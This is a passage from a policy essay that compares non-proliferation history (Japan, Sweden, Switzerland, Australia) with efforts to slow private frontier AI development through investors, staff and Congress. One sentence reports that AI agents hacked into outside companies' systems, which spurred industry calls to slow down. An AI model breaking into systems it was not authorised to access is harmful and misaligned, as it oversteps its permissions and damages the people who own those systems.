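The policy held even though some of the players disliked it. The utilities had come to doubt that reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, was worth the money. But if Japan gave up on reprocessing, the used fuel would count as waste, and the governors would not accept permanent waste storage. With nowhere to put the fuel, the utilities might have had to close ordinary nuclear power stations too. So they continued with the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, even though its opening had been postponed eighteen times.

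New plants were easier to stop because each one needed a governor's agreement. The national parliament had to pass a law to override a governor's refusal to license a plant. In 1996 the voters of Maki, a town in Niigata Prefecture, blocked the sale of land for a power plant, and other towns then held their own votes. Hymans considers local opposition a key reason why Japan had only about half as many nuclear plants in 2011 as forecasters in the 1970s had expected it to have by 2000. But the national players ignored the governors of Fukui, Niigata and Fukushima, whose prefectures had 60% of the country's nuclear capacity, when they called for a national pause.

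Hymans was writing in August 2011, five months after the meltdown, which is early to call a policy immovable. He noted himself that Germany had reacted faster than Japan. But his argument about reactors matters more for AI than his argument about the bomb, because AI companies, their data centers and their customers already exist. Someone who wanted to halt their work by national decision would be in Kan's position. The governors' position is closer to that of someone who wanted to refuse a new site.

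### What else stopped Sweden and Switzerland

American pressure on Sweden began before the bombing of Hiroshima. On July 27, 1945, the American ambassador told the Swedish foreign ministry that the United States was experimenting with military uses of uranium and wanted first claim on all the uranium Sweden mined. Sweden had the only very large deposits in the West that the United States and Britain did not already control. *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (Jonter 1999), a study based partly on American archives, reports that the Swedish government refused this request but promised to control exports.

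Until about 1953, the United States mainly tried to keep nuclear materials and know-how away from Sweden. It then began helping Sweden on terms meant to prevent a Swedish bomb. Sweden could buy enriched uranium if it agreed not to use it for weapons, and American officials inspected the material once or twice a year from 1960 to 1972. The United States also cut the price of the uranium at the end of the 1950s. Enriched uranium is the fuel for light-water reactors, and it is harder to get weapons-grade material from their used fuel than from the used fuel of Sweden's heavy-water design. According to Jonter, Sweden concluded that heavy-water reactors were too expensive for making electricity when a cheaper kind was available.

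The American offer of cheap fuel probably also gave opponents of a Swedish bomb another decision to block. Once Sweden switched to light-water reactors, its energy program could no longer double as preparation for a bomb. Supporters of the bomb would have had to ask for a separate reactor that made no commercial sense, and explain why they wanted it.

Sweden also tried to buy finished weapons. By the mid-1950s its officials had realized that making them at home would cost much more than they had thought four or five years earlier, so they asked American officials informally about buying them. The Americans replied that their law allowed such help only for countries with a mutual defense agreement, which Sweden could not sign without giving up its neutrality.

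The Swedish officers who counted on American nuclear protection were nearly right. A 1960 US National Security Council paper said that the United States should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, though Jonter found no evidence that anybody told the Swedish government. Sweden was relying on an alliance it had declined to join, and Cole finds this logic astonishing in his RAND study, *Sweden Without the Bomb*. Belief in American protection still made it easier for officers and Conservatives to give up the bomb.

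Recent events fit this explanation. OSW's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, reports that Sweden's prime minister confirmed in January that the country was talking to France and Britain about protection by their nuclear weapons. In February the chief of defense suggested considering a European deterrent so that Sweden would depend less on the United States. Sweden seems to have reopened the subject because of doubts about relying on America, without any obvious change in its veto points. But these leaders were discussing shared or allied weapons, which would be a much smaller step than a Swedish bomb.

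The wish for protection favored building a Swedish bomb, but the fear of becoming a target counted against it. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, describes a Soviet warning that no nuclear deterrent could be neutral. Swedish leaders reasoned that a bomb would make an attack on Sweden more likely if the superpowers went to war. Cole also stresses that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all at once, and the Social Democrats would not give up the welfare state. He adds a domestic cause that had little to do with veto points. Swedish leaders had talked so much about disarmament, even as weapons research continued, that voters came to see the bomb as un-Swedish, and the leaders then feared the political consequences of building it.

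The Swiss evidence is thinner. The usual explanation is that the Swiss wanted a bomb when they felt exposed after the Second World War and lost interest when they felt safer. Nilsson and Wyss (2016), in *The Armed Neutrality Paradox*, also found that supplying military technology to Sweden and Switzerland gave the United States leverage over their armed forces. But their study covers the late 1940s and early 1950s, before the Swiss votes and the serious planning, so it doesn't show that the Americans used this leverage against a Swiss bomb.

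Cost alone doesn't explain the Swiss outcome very well. The planners' cheapest estimate in 1963 was about half of what 100 Mirage fighters would have cost after the overrun. Even if the planners were far too optimistic, Switzerland could probably have paid for a small program. The Mirage affair made the money embarrassing to ask for, which is a better argument for the budget as a veto point than for cost as such. (The 400 warheads the planners had in mind by 1968 were a different matter.)

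### Democracies that built the bomb

Britain, France and India all built nuclear weapons as democracies. Britain made plutonium for bombs at Calder Hall, a power station that also supplied the electricity grid. France did much of its early work under short-lived coalition governments, each of which had several veto players by Tsebelis's general count. Nuclear weapons have often been popular in France and India, so public opinion did not necessarily help opponents.

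Several statistical studies have found little difference between democracies and dictatorships in whether they seek nuclear weapons. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, found no clear effect of democracy on whether states explored or pursued them. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, found a negligible effect. If elected parliaments and competing parties strongly restrained weapons programs, these studies ought to have found a larger difference.

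Hymans argues that even democracies kept nuclear decisions away from ordinary politics. Most copied the secrecy of the American wartime project and put an atomic energy commission directly under the top leader. India strongly opposed nuclear weapons in 1948, but its Atomic Energy Act of that year gave the central government a monopoly on atomic research and materials and let the new commission use state secrecy to block parliamentary oversight. Indian politics had many veto players, but nuclear policy had only one. Fifty years later, a newly elected prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, secretly decided on his own to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal.

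This is a plausible reason for the weak results, and it fits the Swedish case, where the opposition became effective only after the issue had spread beyond a small circle of insiders. Testing it properly would require counting the veto players in nuclear policy in many countries, including those that built the bomb. Hymans does this in detail only for Japan.

Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, instead compared personalist dictatorships with all other governments from 1946 to 2009. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader controls the army, the party and appointments, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. They used two lists of which countries had pursued the bomb and when.

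| | Singh and Way's list | Jo and Gartzke's list |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which personalist regimes pursued the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Years in which all other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes compared with others, after adjustment | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Programs started | 17 | 15 |

The adjusted figures account for a country's number of neighbors, material power and income, and leave out economies too small for a bomb program. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) When Way and Weeks compared personalist regimes with democracies, putting other dictatorships in a separate category, the result hardly changed.

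Personalist dictators face almost no veto players, but Way and Weeks argue that they also want the bomb more, because they fear foreign intervention and don't trust their own generals with a strong conventional army. The figures can't separate the effect of having few veto players from that of wanting the bomb more. They also rest on very few cases. When Way and Weeks looked only at the start of programs, which is the fairest test of who chooses to begin, the estimated effect of personalist rule was smaller, and in some versions of the analysis it missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

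The lists are of limited use for Sweden and Switzerland. Jo and Gartzke count Sweden as having had a weapons program, but Singh and Way do not. Neither list includes Switzerland among the countries that pursued the bomb, although Singh and Way record that it explored the idea. All these studies examine which countries start or pursue a program, but anyone hoping to halt an effort already under way needs to know why programs end.

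### What the delay was worth

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia were all small states that ended up without the bomb, but several causes acted on each of them at once, and nobody can say precisely how much each one mattered. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, lists public opposition, the conflict between civilian and military aims, American policy and the growing international norm against proliferation, without claiming that any one was enough.

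The order of events offers some evidence that the split among Sweden's Social Democrats mattered. When the party first postponed its decision, in February 1956, the prime minister leaned toward the bomb and the officers were united behind it. A poll the next year found the public almost evenly split. The United States did not settle on firm opposition until 1960, and the cheap uranium came at the end of the 1950s. Most of the rival causes were still weak, so a united party might well have approved the bomb before they took hold. Approval would not have guaranteed a bomb, since Sweden had no ready supply of plutonium and the Americans would have had years to object.

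Australia is the closest case to a single domestic veto stopping a project, because McMahon shelved a reactor that Gorton had wanted. But Gorton had already signed the treaty by then. The Swiss government had never been eager, so the refusal of 1964 may only have hastened an end that was already likely.

Hymans thinks a Japanese government could not move toward a bomb quickly or secretly, so opposition parties, foreign governments and financial markets would have time to push back. In his account, as in Sweden, domestic vetoes matter partly because they give other pressures time to build.

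Those pressures could instead have pushed Sweden toward a bomb. Swedish scientists spent the same decade preparing, and Jonter estimates that by 1968 the country could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years. If the Soviet threat had grown or the Americans had lost interest in protecting Sweden, the country would have been much closer to a bomb after years of postponement than after a plain refusal in 1956.

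## Who has to say yes for private AI development to continue?

A state bomb program needs continued public consent, while a private AI company may keep training stronger models until a law forbids it. A veto that could stop a bomb program can therefore protect an AI company by blocking such a law.

The same legislators who can obstruct a nuclear weapons program by refusing to fund it may be able to protect AI companies by rejecting bills that would restrict them. Japan's nuclear industry benefited in this way when other veto players blocked Naoto Kan's plan to give up nuclear energy.

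As a rough illustration, suppose that three bodies must all agree to any decision, and that each independently has an even chance of saying yes. A yearly grant for a public program then has a one in eight chance of passing (½ × ½ × ½), so the program will probably stop. A ban on private work also has a one in eight chance of passing, so the private work has a seven in eight chance of continuing. With six bodies, the public program's chance of surviving the year falls to 1 in 64, while the private industry's rises to 63 in 64.

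A legislature that refused last year will probably refuse again, so its votes aren't independent in the way coin tosses are. The example also omits an advantage for opponents of AI, which is that a permanent ban has to pass only once, while a public program needs approval every year. The same veto players can then block the ban's repeal. Ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty had roughly this effect in Australia.

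The United States put nuclear technology under public control before a private industry could develop. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related processes and technical information (Vermeer, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, RAND, 2024). Companies therefore could not build a business in fissionable material and then defend it in Congress, whereas AI companies already have a business to defend. Congress could still require a license for every large model, but veto players could block the licensing law.

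### The scale of the private money

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centers, equipment and other long-lived assets, or about $2.3 billion a day. Their spending rose 84% in a year, according to the figures Fitzgerald (2026) compiled in *Follow the CAPEX*. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and more in 2027. Not all of this is for AI. About a third of Amazon's spending, for instance, went to businesses other than cloud computing.

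Much of the money goes to Nvidia, which designs the chips most developers use. Its revenue in the quarter ending October 25 was $115.8 billion, about double the figure from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it.

The companies have promised even more for later years. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, puts the future commitments of the same four companies and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. Some of these payments are due over decades, and some are for things like consumer hardware and content licenses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier.

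Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is much smaller than any of these companies but has made financial commitments on a similar scale. It disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments not included in that total. The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

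No legislature had to appropriate this money. Congress can refuse to fund public AI research, but that would leave the companies' own budgets untouched.

### Eight consents for one training project

A company that is legally free to run a very large training project still needs the agreement of at least eight groups, any of which could in principle refuse. In the table, a consent is political if voters, elected officials or public regulators decide whether to give it.

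| Who has to agree | To what | Political? | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Lending money or buying shares | No | New money costs more; developers with little cash suffer first |
| Company leaders | Starting the project, and later releasing the model | No | One company's project ends |
| Staff | Designing the model and running the training | No | Delay until the company hires replacements |
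| Chip suppliers | Selling and delivering the chips | Partly: governments can restrict exports | Delay, possibly for several developers at once |
| Landowners | Selling or leasing a site | Only if the land is public | The company looks for another site |
| Local planners | Allowing construction | Yes | Delay, relocation or new conditions |
| Power utilities | Connecting the site and supplying electricity | Partly: public regulators oversee many utilities | Delay, or the company builds its own supply |
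| Customers | Paying for the finished model | Only if the customer is a government | Revenue falls, usually gradually |

This is a serious objection to the idea that private AI development needs nobody's permission. But in the table, only the local planners' consent is wholly political, and they can refuse a building but have no say over the company's other sites. The federal government can sometimes help companies bypass them. For example, CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* mentions a Trump administration idea to use private equity to build data centers on Army bases.

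Most of these groups also consent only once, near the start. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is an example. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that funds of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, which raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta owns a smaller share and plans to rent the site from 2029. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it to 20 years. If Meta leaves before then, it has to compensate the bondholders for any losses.

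The bondholders could have refused to lend the money, but now they have good reason to want Meta to finish the building and stay in it. Meta can choose to leave when the first lease ends, but the compensation clause could make that expensive.

### No single program to cancel

A single project can continue only if everyone whose consent it needs keeps giving it. But several companies run such projects at the same time, and any one of them can keep the national push going.

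Suppose five developers each have an independent 80% chance of having to stop within a year. The chance that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten developers it is about 11%. A state program usually has one owner, so if that owner has the same 80% chance of having to stop, the whole program does too.

Competition also discourages any one company from stopping, since a board that considers a pause knows that it can't make its rivals pause.

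The government once had an AI program it could cancel, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran this ten-year effort to develop "machines that think". In the early 1990s it dropped the program and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modeling nuclear explosions. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, who writes on AI law and governance, lists the initiative among abandoned technologies.

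The calculation assumed that the five developers were independent, but they raise money in the same financial markets and buy largely from the same chip supplier, Nvidia. If Nvidia refused to sell to them, nearly all of them would be hurt at once. But Nvidia gets about 93% of its revenue from data centers, so it would be giving up almost its entire business. Google could also continue for a while with its own TPU chips, which it sells to others too.

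Private AI development also depends on foreign cooperation further up the supply chain. CSIS notes that companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have skills in making advanced chips that the United States can't easily bring home. China controls 98% of the world's supply of gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, and during a trade dispute it restricted exports of critical minerals before backing down. A foreign government could therefore damage the American push more than most domestic veto players could, at least for a time.

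### Could investors stop it?

Investors are probably the private group best placed to slow every developer at once, and they became nervous in the fall of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell about 13% after it announced record results, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), which also mentions an accounting investigation and changes in the company's leadership.

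A lower share price matters to a company when it wants to sell new shares, because they bring in less money, and it may also make lenders more cautious. It doesn't take money out of the company, because anyone buying existing shares pays the seller. A company that can pay for its data centers out of its own earnings can therefore ignore a low share price for quite a long time.

Fewer companies can now do that. Free cash flow is roughly the cash left after a company runs its business and pays for new assets. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion of it over twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. In the latest quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. Anthropic depends on investors even more. Its growth slowed in the third quarter and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs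 jumped in the third quarter*). It was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. If investors turned away, Anthropic would probably be in trouble long before Google.

The sell-off had not visibly cut spending by mid-November. Twelve days after the November 5 fall, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, 12% more than the quarter before. This is weak evidence of the sell-off's effect, because customers order chips well in advance. A loss of confidence in November might not affect construction until late 2027.

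Even a severe shortage of money would probably delay AI development rather than halt it. Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, so developers could keep training models on machines they already own. Investors who left because returns were poor would also come back if returns improved. They are not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, because each investor decides separately and a majority can't stop the rest from lending.

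Politics can still affect AI through investors. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported worries that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, although no new law had passed. In an extreme case described in Maas's essay, nobody pursued mechanized sawmills in England for centuries because many people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Congress might therefore slow AI a little just by debating restrictions, though the effect would probably wear off if investors watched bill after bill fail.

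### Staff and company leaders

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones.

The employees who signed were asking for a government decision, not refusing to work. Like the women's federation in Sweden's Social Democratic Party, they have no veto. But the federation belonged to a governing party that feared a split, while the employees have to persuade politicians who don't depend on them. Any law they want still has to get past the usual veto players.

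Researchers have sometimes stopped their own work. In the 1970s, geneticists called for a pause in certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms, and their colleagues widely observed it. Vermeer attributes the pause's success to a small community that agreed on the risks and kept to narrow technical questions. Everyone also understood the pause was temporary.

A later attempt was less successful. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on changing human embryos in ways that children would inherit, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies with edited genes. When researchers then asked for a worldwide moratorium, many leading scientists said it was unnecessary. By then, more people were involved and commercial interests were stronger.

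AI looks more like the embryo case. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a call to pause the largest AI experiments. Vermeer writes that developers promptly ignored it, as did many of the people who had written or signed it.

A strike could do more than a letter, especially if it included a few employees whose skills were hard to replace. But it would have to spread across companies, because a strike at one company would delay only that company. The automation that worries the signatories would also weaken their bargaining power, because developers would need fewer researchers.

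Company leaders have more direct control. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with American presidents, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. A company head can likewise decide to release a model that might harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through people who misused it. Gibbons considers the comparison a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility.

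The comparison is weaker when the leader says no, because a president who decides against a launch prevents it, while a company head who holds back a model does not stop competitors from releasing theirs.

Replacing a leader may not change much either. Australia's reactor project did stall after John Gorton lost office, because his successor had opposed it. By contrast, Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had stepped down as chief executive by the time of the November results, but the company still reported record revenue and forecast more. His interim replacement, Colette Kress, was already the chief financial officer, and the company's policy did not change.

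### Is the bomb a useful comparison?

Scholars disagree about how much nuclear history can teach us about AI. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history. A frequent objection is that the technologies are too different. Private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Software is also harder to monitor than uranium, and there is no consensus about AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

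Hatz accepts these differences but doesn't think they make the comparison useless. It is worth knowing if a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. The reversed effect of a veto is one such lesson, and we could easily miss it if we looked only at the similarities between the two technologies. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups, covering early efforts at control, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of the groups covers why particular countries gave up their own bomb programs.

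Vermeer says nuclear-style controls might suit AI if it threatened serious and widespread harm, took great resources to develop, and depended on physical things that governments could monitor. The spending figures suggest that frontier AI does take great resources, and its chips and data centers are physical. But the finished model is a set of files that people can copy. Vermeer also doubts that a moratorium would work unless people agreed on the risks, though he says a frightening incident might lead them to agree.

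Gibbons is more worried about how the comparison affects policy. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The label is misleading about who could stop AI, because it suggests that AI development is a government program that a government could end.

Maas identifies features that seem to have helped countries give up technologies in the past: long and uncertain development, nothing profitable to sell before the product worked, one institution that clearly owned the work, and public dislike of the technology. Maas considers all of these weaker or missing in AI.

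The nuclear cases mostly support him. Sweden and Australia tried to give their programs a commercial product by presenting the reactors as sources of electricity, and their bomb options weakened when the reactors became uneconomic. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they train the next one. It is less clear whether they profit from this, as Anthropic's operating loss shows, but revenue and the hope of profit have been enough to keep them funded.

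Maas also warns against too much pessimism. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries undertook or considered ended without a bomb, and people tend to forget technologies that nobody built. But nearly all his examples of deliberate abandonment were government projects, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons. Among his private examples, legal uncertainty held back the English sawmills, and American drivers abandoned electric cars for gasoline ones in the early 1900s.

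## Can divided parties or a deadlocked Congress stop AI development?

Divided parties can keep Congress from passing a law, but AI companies don't need a new law to train their models. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law restraining frontier AI and had repeatedly failed to give the industry the protection from state laws that many companies wanted, yet development continued.

### Where a restrictive bill can die

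A House bill that forbids training any model larger than today's would go to a committee, probably Energy and Commerce, whose chair decides whether the committee votes on it. If the committee approves the bill, the Speaker and the other leaders of the majority decide whether the full House votes. If the chair or the leaders refuse, members can force a vote of the full House with a petition signed by 218 of the 435, but few petitions collect that many names.

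The Senate has its own committees, and on the floor most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Both chambers have to pass the same text. If the President vetoes it, 34 senators or 146 representatives can uphold the veto when every member votes. Companies can challenge the law in court, and judges may suspend it while they hear the case.

Supporters also have to pass a bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again in the next Congress.

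AI bills have mostly stalled early in the legislative process. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a bill that week on what data centers pay for electricity. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives the positions of the Senate leaders and the President that month.

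| Stage | Who can block the bill | Where AI bills stood in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | The chair, or a majority of the committee | Eleven had passed this stage |
| House floor | The Speaker, or a majority of the House | None of the eleven had come to a vote |
| Senate committee | The chair, or a majority of the committee | Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was unsure of bipartisan agreement |
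| Senate floor | 41 senators | The majority leader, John Thune, was unsure his own AI bill would get any traction |
| President | The President, if 34 senators or 146 representatives agree | Donald Trump opposed new restrictions |
| Courts | Judges, if somebody sues | There was no federal frontier AI law to challenge |

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on development. On the 0 to 10 scale used earlier, his preferred policy was close to the status quo of 1. No bill resembling a halt could pass while he controlled the House floor, no matter how many senators wanted one.

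### The protection the industry didn't get

Many AI companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty different state rules. Federal preemption would give them that, but it requires an act of Congress, so veto points work against the industry here.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year pause on the enforcement of state AI laws into Trump's large budget bill. This was the easiest route, because a budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where they held 53 seats. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the pause. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the pause. Opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because supporters of the pause, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. But the pause failed because Republicans were split, and some wanted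 their states to stay free to protect children and artists from AI.

By that November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass preemption, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They considered adding it to the annual defense bill but could not get it in. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

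The next attempt offered Democrats something in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. On June 4, 2026, they published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined federal oversight of frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

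Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the oversight part as the FRONTIER Act. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put heavier duties on the developers that had spent the most on AI over the previous 36 months. It still included preemption, and Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised its uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

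This was the sort of trade that Ganghof says can get a bill past many veto players. Companies and Republicans would get relief from state laws, and Democrats would get federal oversight. Senate negotiators were working on a similar bargain in September. Their draft would have overridden state laws but imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

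Too many Democrats and safety groups thought they would have to give up too much. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), a signatory, asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further.

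By December the leading bills had dropped the trade, and none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer had Obernolte's name on it, although she was still talking to him.

Dropping preemption may have made these bills better but harder to pass, since preemption had brought Obernolte in. But another Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, supports one of the December proposals partly because it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards.

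The industry's defeat left states free to write AI laws, so deadlock in Washington did hurt the companies somewhat. But it slowed their research little, if at all, because the main state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, not to stop development.

### When the companies asked to slow down

In September 2026 some of the industry's leaders asked for restrictions. AI agents had hacked into outside companies' systems over the summer, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly expressed fears about the technology. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support.

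Congress did nothing on AI before the midterm elections. Lawmakers of both parties told the Associated Press that they expected none of the pending bills to move, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other work Congress hadn't finished, such as a budget.

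Warner's rule has some support. Cooperation between the parties tends to revive in crises, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). After the January 6 attack and the COVID pandemic, Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. But two of those laws mostly spent money, which is easier to agree on than restraining a profitable industry. Alarm over the hacking incidents of 2026 led to several bipartisan bills, but there was no vote on any of them.

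Johnson told the executives that they should slow down if they wanted to, although none of them could make their rivals do the same. Trump called the warnings a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Both parties were divided. Among Republicans, Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry. Josh Hawley of Missouri, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on a federal program to test advanced models. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Nathaniel Moran of Texas had joined the Democrat Ted Lieu on a stronger version that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Among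 Democrats, the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing, though many Democrats disliked her bill. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Doing something about AI probably had more support than any particular bill. A party leader who wanted no law could take no action on the competing proposals.

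The White House acted on its own instead. In September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business) signed an accord with the administration. In early December they agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it is to put minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

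The accord got past the deadlock because it required no action by Congress. It is also voluntary, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and does not require any company to stop training.

### Five proposals and the power to stop

Proposals to restrict AI became much stronger after the election. Three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on December 3; and the SAFE AI Act, which Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, released as a draft on December 2.

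The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of these bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations for testing. The MONITOR Act also relies on them, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the default would change from release to no release. Hashim and colleagues write that the administration already works roughly this way without a law.

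The SAFE AI Act goes furthest into the development process. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable if their models unintentionally harmed third parties. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources used to build them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

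Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects in its headline that the ban would cover systems already in use. If that is right, the bill would go well beyond a halt as defined here, which would not affect existing models. In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

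*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Amodei, outlines a law but is not itself a bill. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

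| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | New power to stop development? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill, with no Republican co-leader | Yes, for a model judged dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Yes, but mainly over release; a company might still train the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft, with one Republican backer | Yes, over release, and over the pace of development through limits on growth |
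| Sanders–Casar ban | Introduced, not law | Yes; the law itself would impose the stop |
| Amodei's outline | Essay | Yes, over risky training, plus a short compulsory delay |

All five would therefore give some power to stop something, but only the Sanders–Casar ban would order a general stop. Under the other four, development would continue unless an official stopped it, or would continue after a wait or an approval. An official with the power to block one model might never want to block them all.

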